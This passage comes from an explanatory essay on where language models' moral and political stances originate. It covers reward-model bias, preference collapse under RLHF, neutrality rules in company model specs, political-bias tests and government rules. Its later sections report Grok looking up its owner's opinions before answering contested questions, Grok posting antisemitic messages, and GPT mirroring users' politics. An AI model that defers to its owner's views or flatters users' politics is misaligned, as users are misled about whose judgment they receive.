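How closely the models matched people overall depended mainly on the model, with scores for all respondents in the PRISM data ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order in which groups ranked was largely similar across models. The average rank correlation between any two models was 0.67 over all the groups, and it was higher for income (0.91) and political party (0.83). The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low. The ranking by education was less consistent across models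 (0.42), so the finding about less-educated people is weaker than the one about people with low incomes.

This looks like the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's finished models, which were closest to liberal, educated and well-off respondents, though the differences were modest. Text-davinci-003's alignment was 0.708 with people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 with those earning under $30,000. For the base model davinci, the figures were 0.777 and 0.801. Text-davinci-003's gap between liberals (0.721) and conservatives (0.683) was somewhat larger.

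One possible explanation is the survey method. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put census questions to 43 models and shuffled the order of the options. When answers were averaged across the different orders, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. Such a model appears closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew surveys, the groups with the most evenly spread answers are the ones Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to base models, including people with low incomes. People over 65 and widowed people, whom every model matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers.

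The same effect could produce Elle's ranking. Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Elle's formula turns these into shares of 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, which would resemble any evenly divided group. If every score were ten times as large, the shares would be 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, with the answers in the same order. Reward models with small differences between their scores could therefore all appear to match low-income respondents without favouring their opinions. This is only an inference, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test reward models.

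They suggest that the shift towards liberal and educated respondents may also be an artefact, caused by models' preference for options in certain positions or with certain labels. That is harder to accept, because Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in a different order and report that the results held. Later models also leaned towards Democratic voters in the writing tasks of *IssueBench*, which had no lettered options. The method probably explains much of the apparent match with poorer respondents, but evidence from several methods supports the liberal lean of finished assistants.

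### A lean that raters need not have supplied

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used a simpler test of reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and compared the scores that reward models gave them. All three open reward models they tested scored left-leaning statements higher on average. One of the three, UltraRM-13b, is also among Elle's seven. So a set of reward models can appear close to less-educated Southerners on one test while one model in the set leans left on another.

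The two results are compatible. In Elle's test, a reward model does well if its scores are distributed like a group's answers, while the test of paired statements measures only which side scores higher. The second test is closer to preference optimization, which favors responses that score higher than the alternatives, so it better indicates the direction in which a reward model would push an assistant.

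Reward models can lean left even when they aren't trained on raters' opinions. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three existing datasets and one of their own, covering subjects such as science and everyday facts, and left out the few political items they found. The models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left.

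The lean varied by topic, and the models trained on truth leaned right on the death penalty. In the researchers' regression, a negative figure means that left-leaning statements scored higher. Adding the figure for the death penalty to the general one gives +0.15 for the models trained on truth and −0.48 for the ordinary reward models. Both kinds favoured the left-leaning side on LGBTQ+ rights (−0.12 and −0.54). Climate change and energy were among the topics with the strongest leans, but there the evidence may support left-leaning statements better. Training for truth doesn't seem to produce a consistent position on moral questions, and raters or other parts of the data may matter more for the death penalty.

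Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the lean. Differences in style between true and false statements didn't explain most of it. GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for the left, which would affect every model in the test. The lean could also come from the base models. All of the truth-trained models started as Pythia models, and Pythia's pretraining text leaned left by Ceron and colleagues' count. A model that learned to associate reliable-sounding text with the left could apply that association when judging truth.

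Other evidence shows that reward models do inherit values in this way. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built from different starting models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built from Llama to versions of "Freedom". The difference was already present in the original Gemma and Llama models.

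Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models and found that the difference shrank as training continued. Removing most of the gap between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built from Qwen still differed from both. Scoring single words such as "love" is very different from taking a position on euthanasia. Still, a reward model evidently reflects more than its raters' opinions, especially when they supplied few comparisons.

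### The direction of a stance and how often a model voices it

These results appear to conflict with those on pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on every issue they tested. Bhatia and colleagues found that models' stances change rapidly when fine-tuning starts, and concluded that this stage largely establishes a model's values. Both can be right, because the first finding is about which side a model favours and the second is about how often it takes any side.

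Three hypothetical models answering questions about euthanasia illustrate the difference. The direction score applies Ceron and colleagues' stance score for documents to the models' answers, excluding neutral ones.

| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 |
| After cautious examples | 9% | 88% | 3% | 0.5 |
| After opinionated examples | 66% | 12% | 22% | 0.5 |

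Bhatia and colleagues' measure shows a large change from fine-tuning in both cases, while the direction score shows none. Some of their real results come close to this pattern. When they applied DPO to the UltraFeedback pairs, the neutral share of answers on abortion fell by 0.13, while support rose by 0.07 and opposition by 0.06. The model took sides more often, with almost no net shift towards support or opposition.

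The experiment with opposing answers shows that the division isn't absolute, since later training can also reverse the direction if the data consistently favor the other side. This wasn't the case for OLMo 3, whose fine-tuning and preference data leaned left even more heavily than its pretraining text. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this account of the division remains untested. A good first test would be to calculate the direction score at each of Bhatia and colleagues' checkpoints.

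If the account is correct, a few thousand cautious examples could make an assistant decline to answer most questions about euthanasia without changing the view it learned from its pretraining text. A user who insisted on a yes or no would probably still get an answer reflecting that view.

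## How preference training turns a split into a single answer

If 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports legalising euthanasia and 40% prefer one that opposes it, an assistant trained with the standard method can end up supporting legalisation 98% of the time. This can happen even when the reward model has learned the 60–40 split exactly.

### From a vote to a score

Call the supporting answer A and the opposing answer B, and let p be the share of all raters who prefer A. Developers usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

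p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training fits the scores to the votes, so we can solve for the gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even vote gives a gap of zero, and a 60% vote for A gives ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high average score without moving too far from the model it started as. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the assistant's probability after training. The assistant maximises:

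Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the assistant has moved, and β sets how heavily training penalises it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution by setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one:

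ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A removes the constant. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp(gap/β):

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and 60% of raters prefer A, the results are:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
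| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At a β of 0.1, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. DPO has the same optimum.

Even at β = 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model chose both answers equally often. If the starting model gave A 10% of the time, the same 60% vote would raise that to 14% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 0.1. As β gets smaller, the assistant keeps less of the starting model's views and eventually exaggerates the majority view among the raters.

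Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the near disappearance of the minority's preferred answer. They focus mainly on the starting model, because if it never gives an answer, multiplying that answer's odds cannot bring it back. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, which they suspect is partly because longer texts are less probable. This doesn't show that the model's stances were equally lopsided, because two texts of different lengths can take the same side.

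Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average score, which the penalty opposes. The second account fits the formula better because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, an assistant trained with no penalty would give the answer preferred by a 51% majority every time. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty is a clumsy way to preserve variety, since it also keeps the assistant close to its starting model.

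### The raters decide which side wins

The formula uses only the pooled vote, so the mix of raters can determine which answer dominates. Suppose 65% of group G and 30% of group H prefer A. With even starting odds and β = 0.1, the assistant's answers depend on the share of raters who come from G:

| Raters from G | Pooled vote for A | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 96% |
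| 62% | 51.7% | 66% |
| 52% | 48.2% | 33% |
| 40% | 44% | 8% |

Nobody in either group changes their mind between the rows. Replacing four people in a pool of 40, about the number of contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, would be enough to move from 52% to 62%.

Reward models that rank answers in the same order can still produce assistants that differ greatly in how often they give the minority's answer. Elle argues that such reward models will produce the same assistant, but the formula implies only that the same answer will be more common. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 between two scores leads the assistant to give the higher-scoring answer 98% of the time, while a gap a tenth as large leads it to give that answer 60% of the time.

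The pooled vote also leaves out how much the answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that if each rater makes only one comparison, the data look the same whether the population doesn't care or is split evenly between strong opposing views. Strong disagreement about abortion could therefore look like indifference in such data.

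### Three answers and the Borda count

Raters often see more than two kinds of answer, including balanced ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores then rank the answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that equals an answer's average chance of beating the others. This is because the best-fitting scores predict the right total of wins for each answer, even when they mispredict individual match-ups, and a higher score always predicts more wins.

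Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers on euthanasia in the order permit, balanced, forbid, and the other 49% rank them balanced, forbid, permit.

| Answer | Preferred to "permit" | Preferred to "balanced" | Preferred to "forbid" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | | 51% | 51% | 0.510 |
| Balanced | 49% | | 100% | 0.745 |
| Forbid | 49% | 0% | | 0.245 |

A majority prefers "permit" to each of the other answers, but the balanced answer has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to "forbid". The best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for the balanced answer, 0 for "permit" and −0.80 for "forbid". If the assistant started out equally likely to give each answer, training at β = 0.1 would make it give the balanced answer 99.9% of the time.

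A model can therefore learn to hedge by default without a neutrality policy, even when most raters would prefer a verdict. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely accepted answers over divisive ones, and that its critics consider this a bias towards blandness.

However, this result depends on how the 49% rank the answers. If they were firm opponents who ranked them forbid, balanced, permit, the counts would be 0.51 for permit, 0.50 for balanced and 0.49 for forbid, and "permit" would win. The balanced answer wins here only when enough raters prefer an answer that takes no side.

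The result also depends on which answers raters see. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues use a more general version that weights each rival answer by how often it appears. With the rankings in the table, "permit" overtakes "balanced" once fewer than 2% of the answers say "forbid". Since a model writes the answers that raters compare, its existing tendency to avoid arguing for a ban could determine whether the trained assistant hedges.

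The result also depends on how a developer processes the votes. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the dissenting votes as noise. Training then ranks answers by how many pairs they win, which would put "permit" first with two wins.

### Whether real models narrow this much

These calculations assume that training reaches the best possible solution, which real training may not. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop training early, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The Borda result also assumes that a reward model can score each answer independently. Real reward models use the same parameters for every answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can make a model score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement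 Learning* (2026) argues that a model unable to reach the ideal solution may also lose variety, settling on a few high-scoring outputs when β is small.

Some evidence fits the prediction, including text-davinci-003's near-certainty on survey questions that divide Americans. Slocum and colleagues found that a Mistral model became more overconfident on factual multiple-choice questions after DPO. They also trained models with DPO and with a method that weakens the sharpening, then collected 32 free-text responses to each of 60 Political Compass statements. The DPO model's responses varied less in how much they agreed with a statement than those produced with the other method.

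Other evidence shows little narrowing. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models' arguments on OpinionQA topics before and after preference training and found that, for most models, their variety stayed about the same or fell slightly. But the study measured how repetitive the arguments were, and a model could give varied arguments for a single conclusion.

The small shifts on abortion after training on UltraFeedback are harder to reconcile with a strong effect. If a model started evenly split, it would take only 51% of raters preferring the supportive answer to raise that answer's share by ten percentage points at β = 0.1. Either the pairs gave almost no signal about abortion, as Bhatia and colleagues believe, or training stopped well short of the optimum. The experiment also does not support the Borda explanation of hedging, because the neutral share of answers on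 abortion, immigration and climate change fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 under all three algorithms. This is a weak test if the pairs gave so little signal, but any hedging in those models came from an earlier stage.

A better test would train copies of one model on opposing answers about euthanasia, with 60% of the labels favouring one side, and vary only β between copies. The formula gives a definite prediction for each copy.

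### Ways to preserve the split

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. The term they add for each answer is −ln π(y), and the best solution becomes:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

If 60% of people vote for answer A, the trained model then gives A 60% of the time, whatever the starting model preferred. The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the optimum. Xiao and colleagues want this only for questions with no single correct answer, so a developer would still have to decide which moral questions qualify.

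Their basic method also damaged the writing. Without a penalty for departing from the starting model, the small model OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They therefore restricted matching to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But matching preferences between pairs of texts evidently doesn't guarantee more varied answers, because in every reported setting for Llama-2-7B, the outputs had lower entropy, the researchers' measure of variety, than those from standard training.

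Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues tested on the political statements, keeps the starting model but gives variety its own weight, α:

π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Suppose the starting model gives A 90% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the trained assistant gives A 65% of the time. With standard training, it gives A 93% of the time at β = 1 and more often at smaller values of β. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from a compromise between standard training and full proportionality, because quality fell as variety increased. They suggest that some disagreement between raters is random error, and that favouring the majority helps remove it. This is a good reason to favour the majority when raters judge which answer is clearer, but a poor one when they judge whether euthanasia is wrong.

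A developer could also try to identify the disagreement before deciding what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the combined data, a drop that revealed the conflict. They then favoured answers whose lowest plausible score was high, which made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful responses. On euthanasia, the same rule would penalise any answer that one side strongly dislikes, and would probably produce more hedging.

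Halpern and colleagues describe a way to preserve the opposing views. A developer trains several reward models whose combined choices match the raters' votes, builds an assistant from each, and picks one assistant at random to answer. They also discuss maximal lotteries, which choose a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. A maximal lottery spreads its choices when majority preferences form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When one answer beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, so in the euthanasia example a 51% majority for "permit" would produce that answer every time.

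Sampling answers in proportion to public opinion, rather than just raters' opinions, requires an estimate of public opinion. Researchers are working on such estimates. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains models to predict how survey answers vary with people's backgrounds, and *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests a method on 28,763 combinations of country and question. Someone would still have to choose which population to use, and models matched to Swedish and Nigerian opinion would give nearly opposite advice on abortion.

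Proportional sampling is attractive for a product with hundreds of millions of users because it stops a narrow majority from supplying nearly all of the advice. But someone deciding whether to help a dying parent end their life receives only one answer. With a 60–40 split, two people who described identical circumstances would get opposite advice 48% of the time. Two human advisers might also disagree, but each could give the reasons that led them to their view. The sampled assistant would argue for whichever side the random draw selected, and might tell the same person the opposite if asked again.

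## What company and government neutrality policies change

A developer that doesn't want its raters to decide what an assistant says about euthanasia can write a rule telling the assistant to give no verdict. Developers around the world now publish such rules in model specifications (model specs), which describe how they intend their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little independent guidance on how to write a model spec.

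### From a written rule to an answer

A neutrality rule affects a model only through training or the prompt, and one way it enters training is through raters. OpenAI planned to use the first draft of its rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2024), to guide researchers and the people who label its training data. It based parts of the draft on instructions it had already used in training, so some of the policy probably influenced earlier models before outsiders could read it. A rater who follows such instructions may have to give a lower score to an answer on abortion that they agree with.

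Developers can also use a rule to generate training examples. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model writes example answers with the relevant policy in its prompt. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

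A company can also use the same neutrality rule to score a model's answers during training. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it rewards Claude for matching a set of written traits, including answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal.

This kind of grading can have a very large effect. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to any neutral answer on euthanasia and 0 to any verdict, and the developer trains with the KL penalty set to β = 0.1. If training reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of a neutral answer relative to either verdict by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000.

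| | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After training | 0.027% | 99.96% | 0.014% |

After training, the model almost never gives a verdict, but when it does, it still supports legalisation twice as often as it opposes it. Answers without a verdict can also still favour one side. If the grader checks only for an explicit verdict, an answer with four good arguments for legalisation and one weak argument against it gets the top score.

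The quickest way for a company to change the views a model expresses is to edit its system prompt. In early July 2025, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X.

### OpenAI's objectivity rule from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's rulebook, now called the Model Spec, has the longest public record of changes. The company has published eight versions: one in May 2024, five in 2025 and two in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

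OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) already included "Assume an objective point of view" among its default behaviours. Users and developers could override defaults but not rules. OpenAI reserved rules for high-stakes dangers and thought they were unsuited to deciding how to approach controversial topics.

OpenAI set a related default that the assistant should not try to change anyone's mind, even about facts. In its example, the assistant tells a user that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists that it is flat, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked for feedback on this default because it was unsure how much responsibility the model had to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

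The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on open discussion. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the company also began to describe a refusal to discuss a topic as "a form of agenda". A model that simply declined to talk about abortion would now break the company's policy. OpenAI started testing how well its models followed the document, using prompts that models had written and experts had reviewed, and ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users.

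Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), the assistant should generally answer a question about whether euthanasia should be legal by describing laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. OpenAI treats questions about fundamental human rights violations separately. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly say that these are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality wherever there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view.

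When there are several legitimate views, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Evidence can only partly settle a question of values, so acceptance matters a good deal, but OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Opponents of abortion would get a sentence if an assistant followed Swedish opinion, but nearly the whole answer if it followed Indonesian opinion.

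OpenAI gives the objectivity rule "user-level authority", which means that an explicit request can override it but a hint cannot. Hints can override the weakest instructions, which OpenAI calls guidelines. OpenAI also promises that personalisation and localisation in ChatGPT won't override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. Developers who build on its models have more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction.

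### What the 2026 reorganisation kept

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The update removed the heading "Seek the truth together", which used to contain the objectivity rule.

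Approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's updated Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

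OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance, including instructions to be warm and to "love humanity". Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. Some additions could affect moral conversations. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model, which the document now calls GPT, must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture and should follow the social and professional norms of the setting it works in. OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" would substitute its own judgment for people's. This supports neutrality on euthanasia, but it applies equally to a model that decides slavery should stay abolished.

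OpenAI's models don't always follow the rule, and the company admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). GPT-5.5 usually argued only the left-leaning side in the Washington Post's test. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT mirrored users' politics on abortion, which is the kind of inference the rule forbids. ChatGPT's memory also moved its election answers slightly towards the user's party, despite the promise about personalisation. The written policy therefore can't fully explain GPT's default stance.

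### Anthropic's constitution and other companies' aims

According to Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude on an 84-page constitution, published in January 2026, that is meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" rather than impose a list of hard-coded rules. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose document he still considers a set of principles and rules of action.

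The two companies nevertheless ask their models to behave in much the same way on contested moral questions. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of a moral divide. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should hold back mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

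The companies differ more on what the model should say about itself when it withholds an opinion. One of the replies OpenAI approved in October 2025 to a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. A researcher who counts refusals would record both responses the same way.

The other large American developers have published less detailed aims. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models had leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to present both sides of contentious issues. Google's guidance for its Gemini app asks for several perspectives on such issues unless the user asks for a specific one. xAI says it wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", which differs from neutrality because it would favor presenting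 one view of euthanasia as correct if the model's reasoning supported that view.

### What the companies' own tests measure

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as one essay for a policy and one against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

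The differences between the top four are too small to mean much, particularly as one of them was the grader. A high score also doesn't show a model's default stance, because nearly every prompt assigns the model a side. A model could write excellent essays for and against euthanasia and still call it wrong whenever someone asked for its opinion. A model that argued equally well for whichever side the prompt assumed would get full marks on Anthropic's test, which measures whether a model serves both sides, but a score near 0 on *VAL-Bench*, which measures whether it contradicts itself.

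OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses prompts that are closer to ordinary questions. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: presenting a political opinion as the answering model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew the most biased answers.

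OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate on contested questions could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 concerned a contested question, almost a tenth of those responses could show signs of bias.

Both tests focus on American politics in English, and neither company published separate scores for abortion, euthanasia or the death penalty. The tests also depend on the developer's view of which topics have two legitimate sides. If a company wrongly treated a contested question as settled, its test would probably omit the question, and its score would not drop.

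### When Grok looked up its owner's opinion

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a disputed question. The programmer Simon Willison asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Other users reported similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration.

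Willison found no instruction in the system prompt telling Grok to do this. xAI said that when asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that xAI had built it, so it looked for statements by xAI or Musk to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

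If that explanation is correct, nobody at xAI had to intend the result, because Grok turned to Musk's views after working out whose product it was. A model's default views are usually explained by pretraining text, raters and written policy, which all act before the conversation begins, but Grok collected Musk's opinion while answering. A model that can search might do the same with any authority it treats as relevant, and most users would not read the record of its searches. The question demanded a one-word answer, so the case doesn't show how often Musk's views affected Grok's longer answers.

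### Government rules

The United States regulates the neutrality of AI models through federal purchasing. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, specification or evaluations. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that tells agencies to write the principles into contracts and lists the documentation they should request from vendors.

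The order applies only to models the government buys, though a company may prefer to train one model for both government and public use. The order asks for neutrality but also takes a side by calling diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and including "transgenderism" and systemic racism in its description of that dogma. People who consider discrimination against transgender people morally wrong would not see this as neutral. Any effect on models' moral answers is hard to detect from outside because companies were already trying to reduce their models' left lean before the order.

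China regulates what models tell the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A 2024 technical standard sets a test for this. A developer needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To prevent models from passing by refusing everything, the standard also requires another 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, culture and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

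These rules mainly concern politics, so a Chinese model could take either side on euthanasia and still comply. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the training text. Waight and colleagues found that state-scripted news alone made a model more favourable to China's leaders, so a model trained on Chinese web text might give many approved answers without being instructed to. Refusals are the clearest sign of a rule, because state media rarely decline to discuss the state's own positions.

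### Who decides what is contested

Each of these policies requires someone to decide which questions call for neutrality. The examples in OpenAI's October 2025 text show how one company decided.

| User's question | Reply OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Context and perspectives, no stance |
| Do you believe in affirmative action? | No opinion, or arguments from both sides |
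| Is it better to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder? | Advantages and drawbacks of each |
| Should slavery be legal? | It is wrong |
| Is it okay to read hardcore erotica with my wife? | Yes, if both are comfortable |
| Is it okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war? | Yes |

The amount of disagreement doesn't explain this sorting. Many religious people believe couples should not read erotica, but OpenAI's preferred reply calls it "perfectly okay", and the company rejects an alternative that tells the user to consider how erotica fits their values. It also rejects a reply that makes the ethical case for adopting a dog, because the tone is too moralistic. Both choices may be sensible, but they give moral approval to reading erotica and withhold it from adopting a dog, and a Catholic bishop or an animal-rights campaigner would have chosen differently.

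OpenAI treats a question as settled if it involves a violation of fundamental human rights, but deciding what counts as a violation still requires judgment. People who believe that a fetus has a right to life think abortion is such a violation, and people who believe that women have a right to end a pregnancy think the same of a ban. Most European governments treat the death penalty as a human rights matter, while some American states carry it out. A developer that classifies abortion and the death penalty as contested has therefore reached a modest moral conclusion, that none of these human rights claims is strong enough to settle the question.

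A developer that used polls to decide which moral questions are settled would still have to choose a threshold and a population. If it called a question settled whenever fewer than 10% of people dissented, then by Pew's figures abortion would be settled in Sweden, where 5% call it unacceptable, and settled the opposite way in Indonesia, where 6% call it acceptable or not a moral issue. It would be contested in the United States. Under the same rule, slavery would have counted as contested in societies where many people defended it, and few people want a model whose objection to slavery depends on a poll.

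Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that objectivity is too incoherent to be useful here. He proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should judge an answer fair, and that the percentage who do should be the same on each side. Developers can measure this, but only after someone has identified the topic as controversial and decided who the sides are.

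Developers have a reasonable reply, most of which OpenAI makes openly. OpenAI concedes that its principle may be controversial, since the assistant may stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong. It answers that the goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and that users can ask for another viewpoint. Condemning slavery and genocide imposes far less on users than taking a side on abortion would, because hardly any users disagree with the condemnation. A published rule also lets people object to a particular decision, which they can't do when the decision exists only in raters' habits or in refusals inherited from another company's model.

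This is a good argument for keeping the list of settled questions short. But a short list still isn't neutral, and the argument is weaker for questions on which opinion differs sharply between countries. If an assistant treats it as settled that homosexuality is acceptable, it rejects the view of most Nigerians. If it presents two sides, it tells gay users in Germany that their relationships are open to moral debate, though very few German adults object to them. Under either policy, the developer has to decide whose objection counts. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the new Model Spec, but people who read the document and send in comments are unlikely to be representative of OpenAI's users.

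## Whether a view from nowhere is possible

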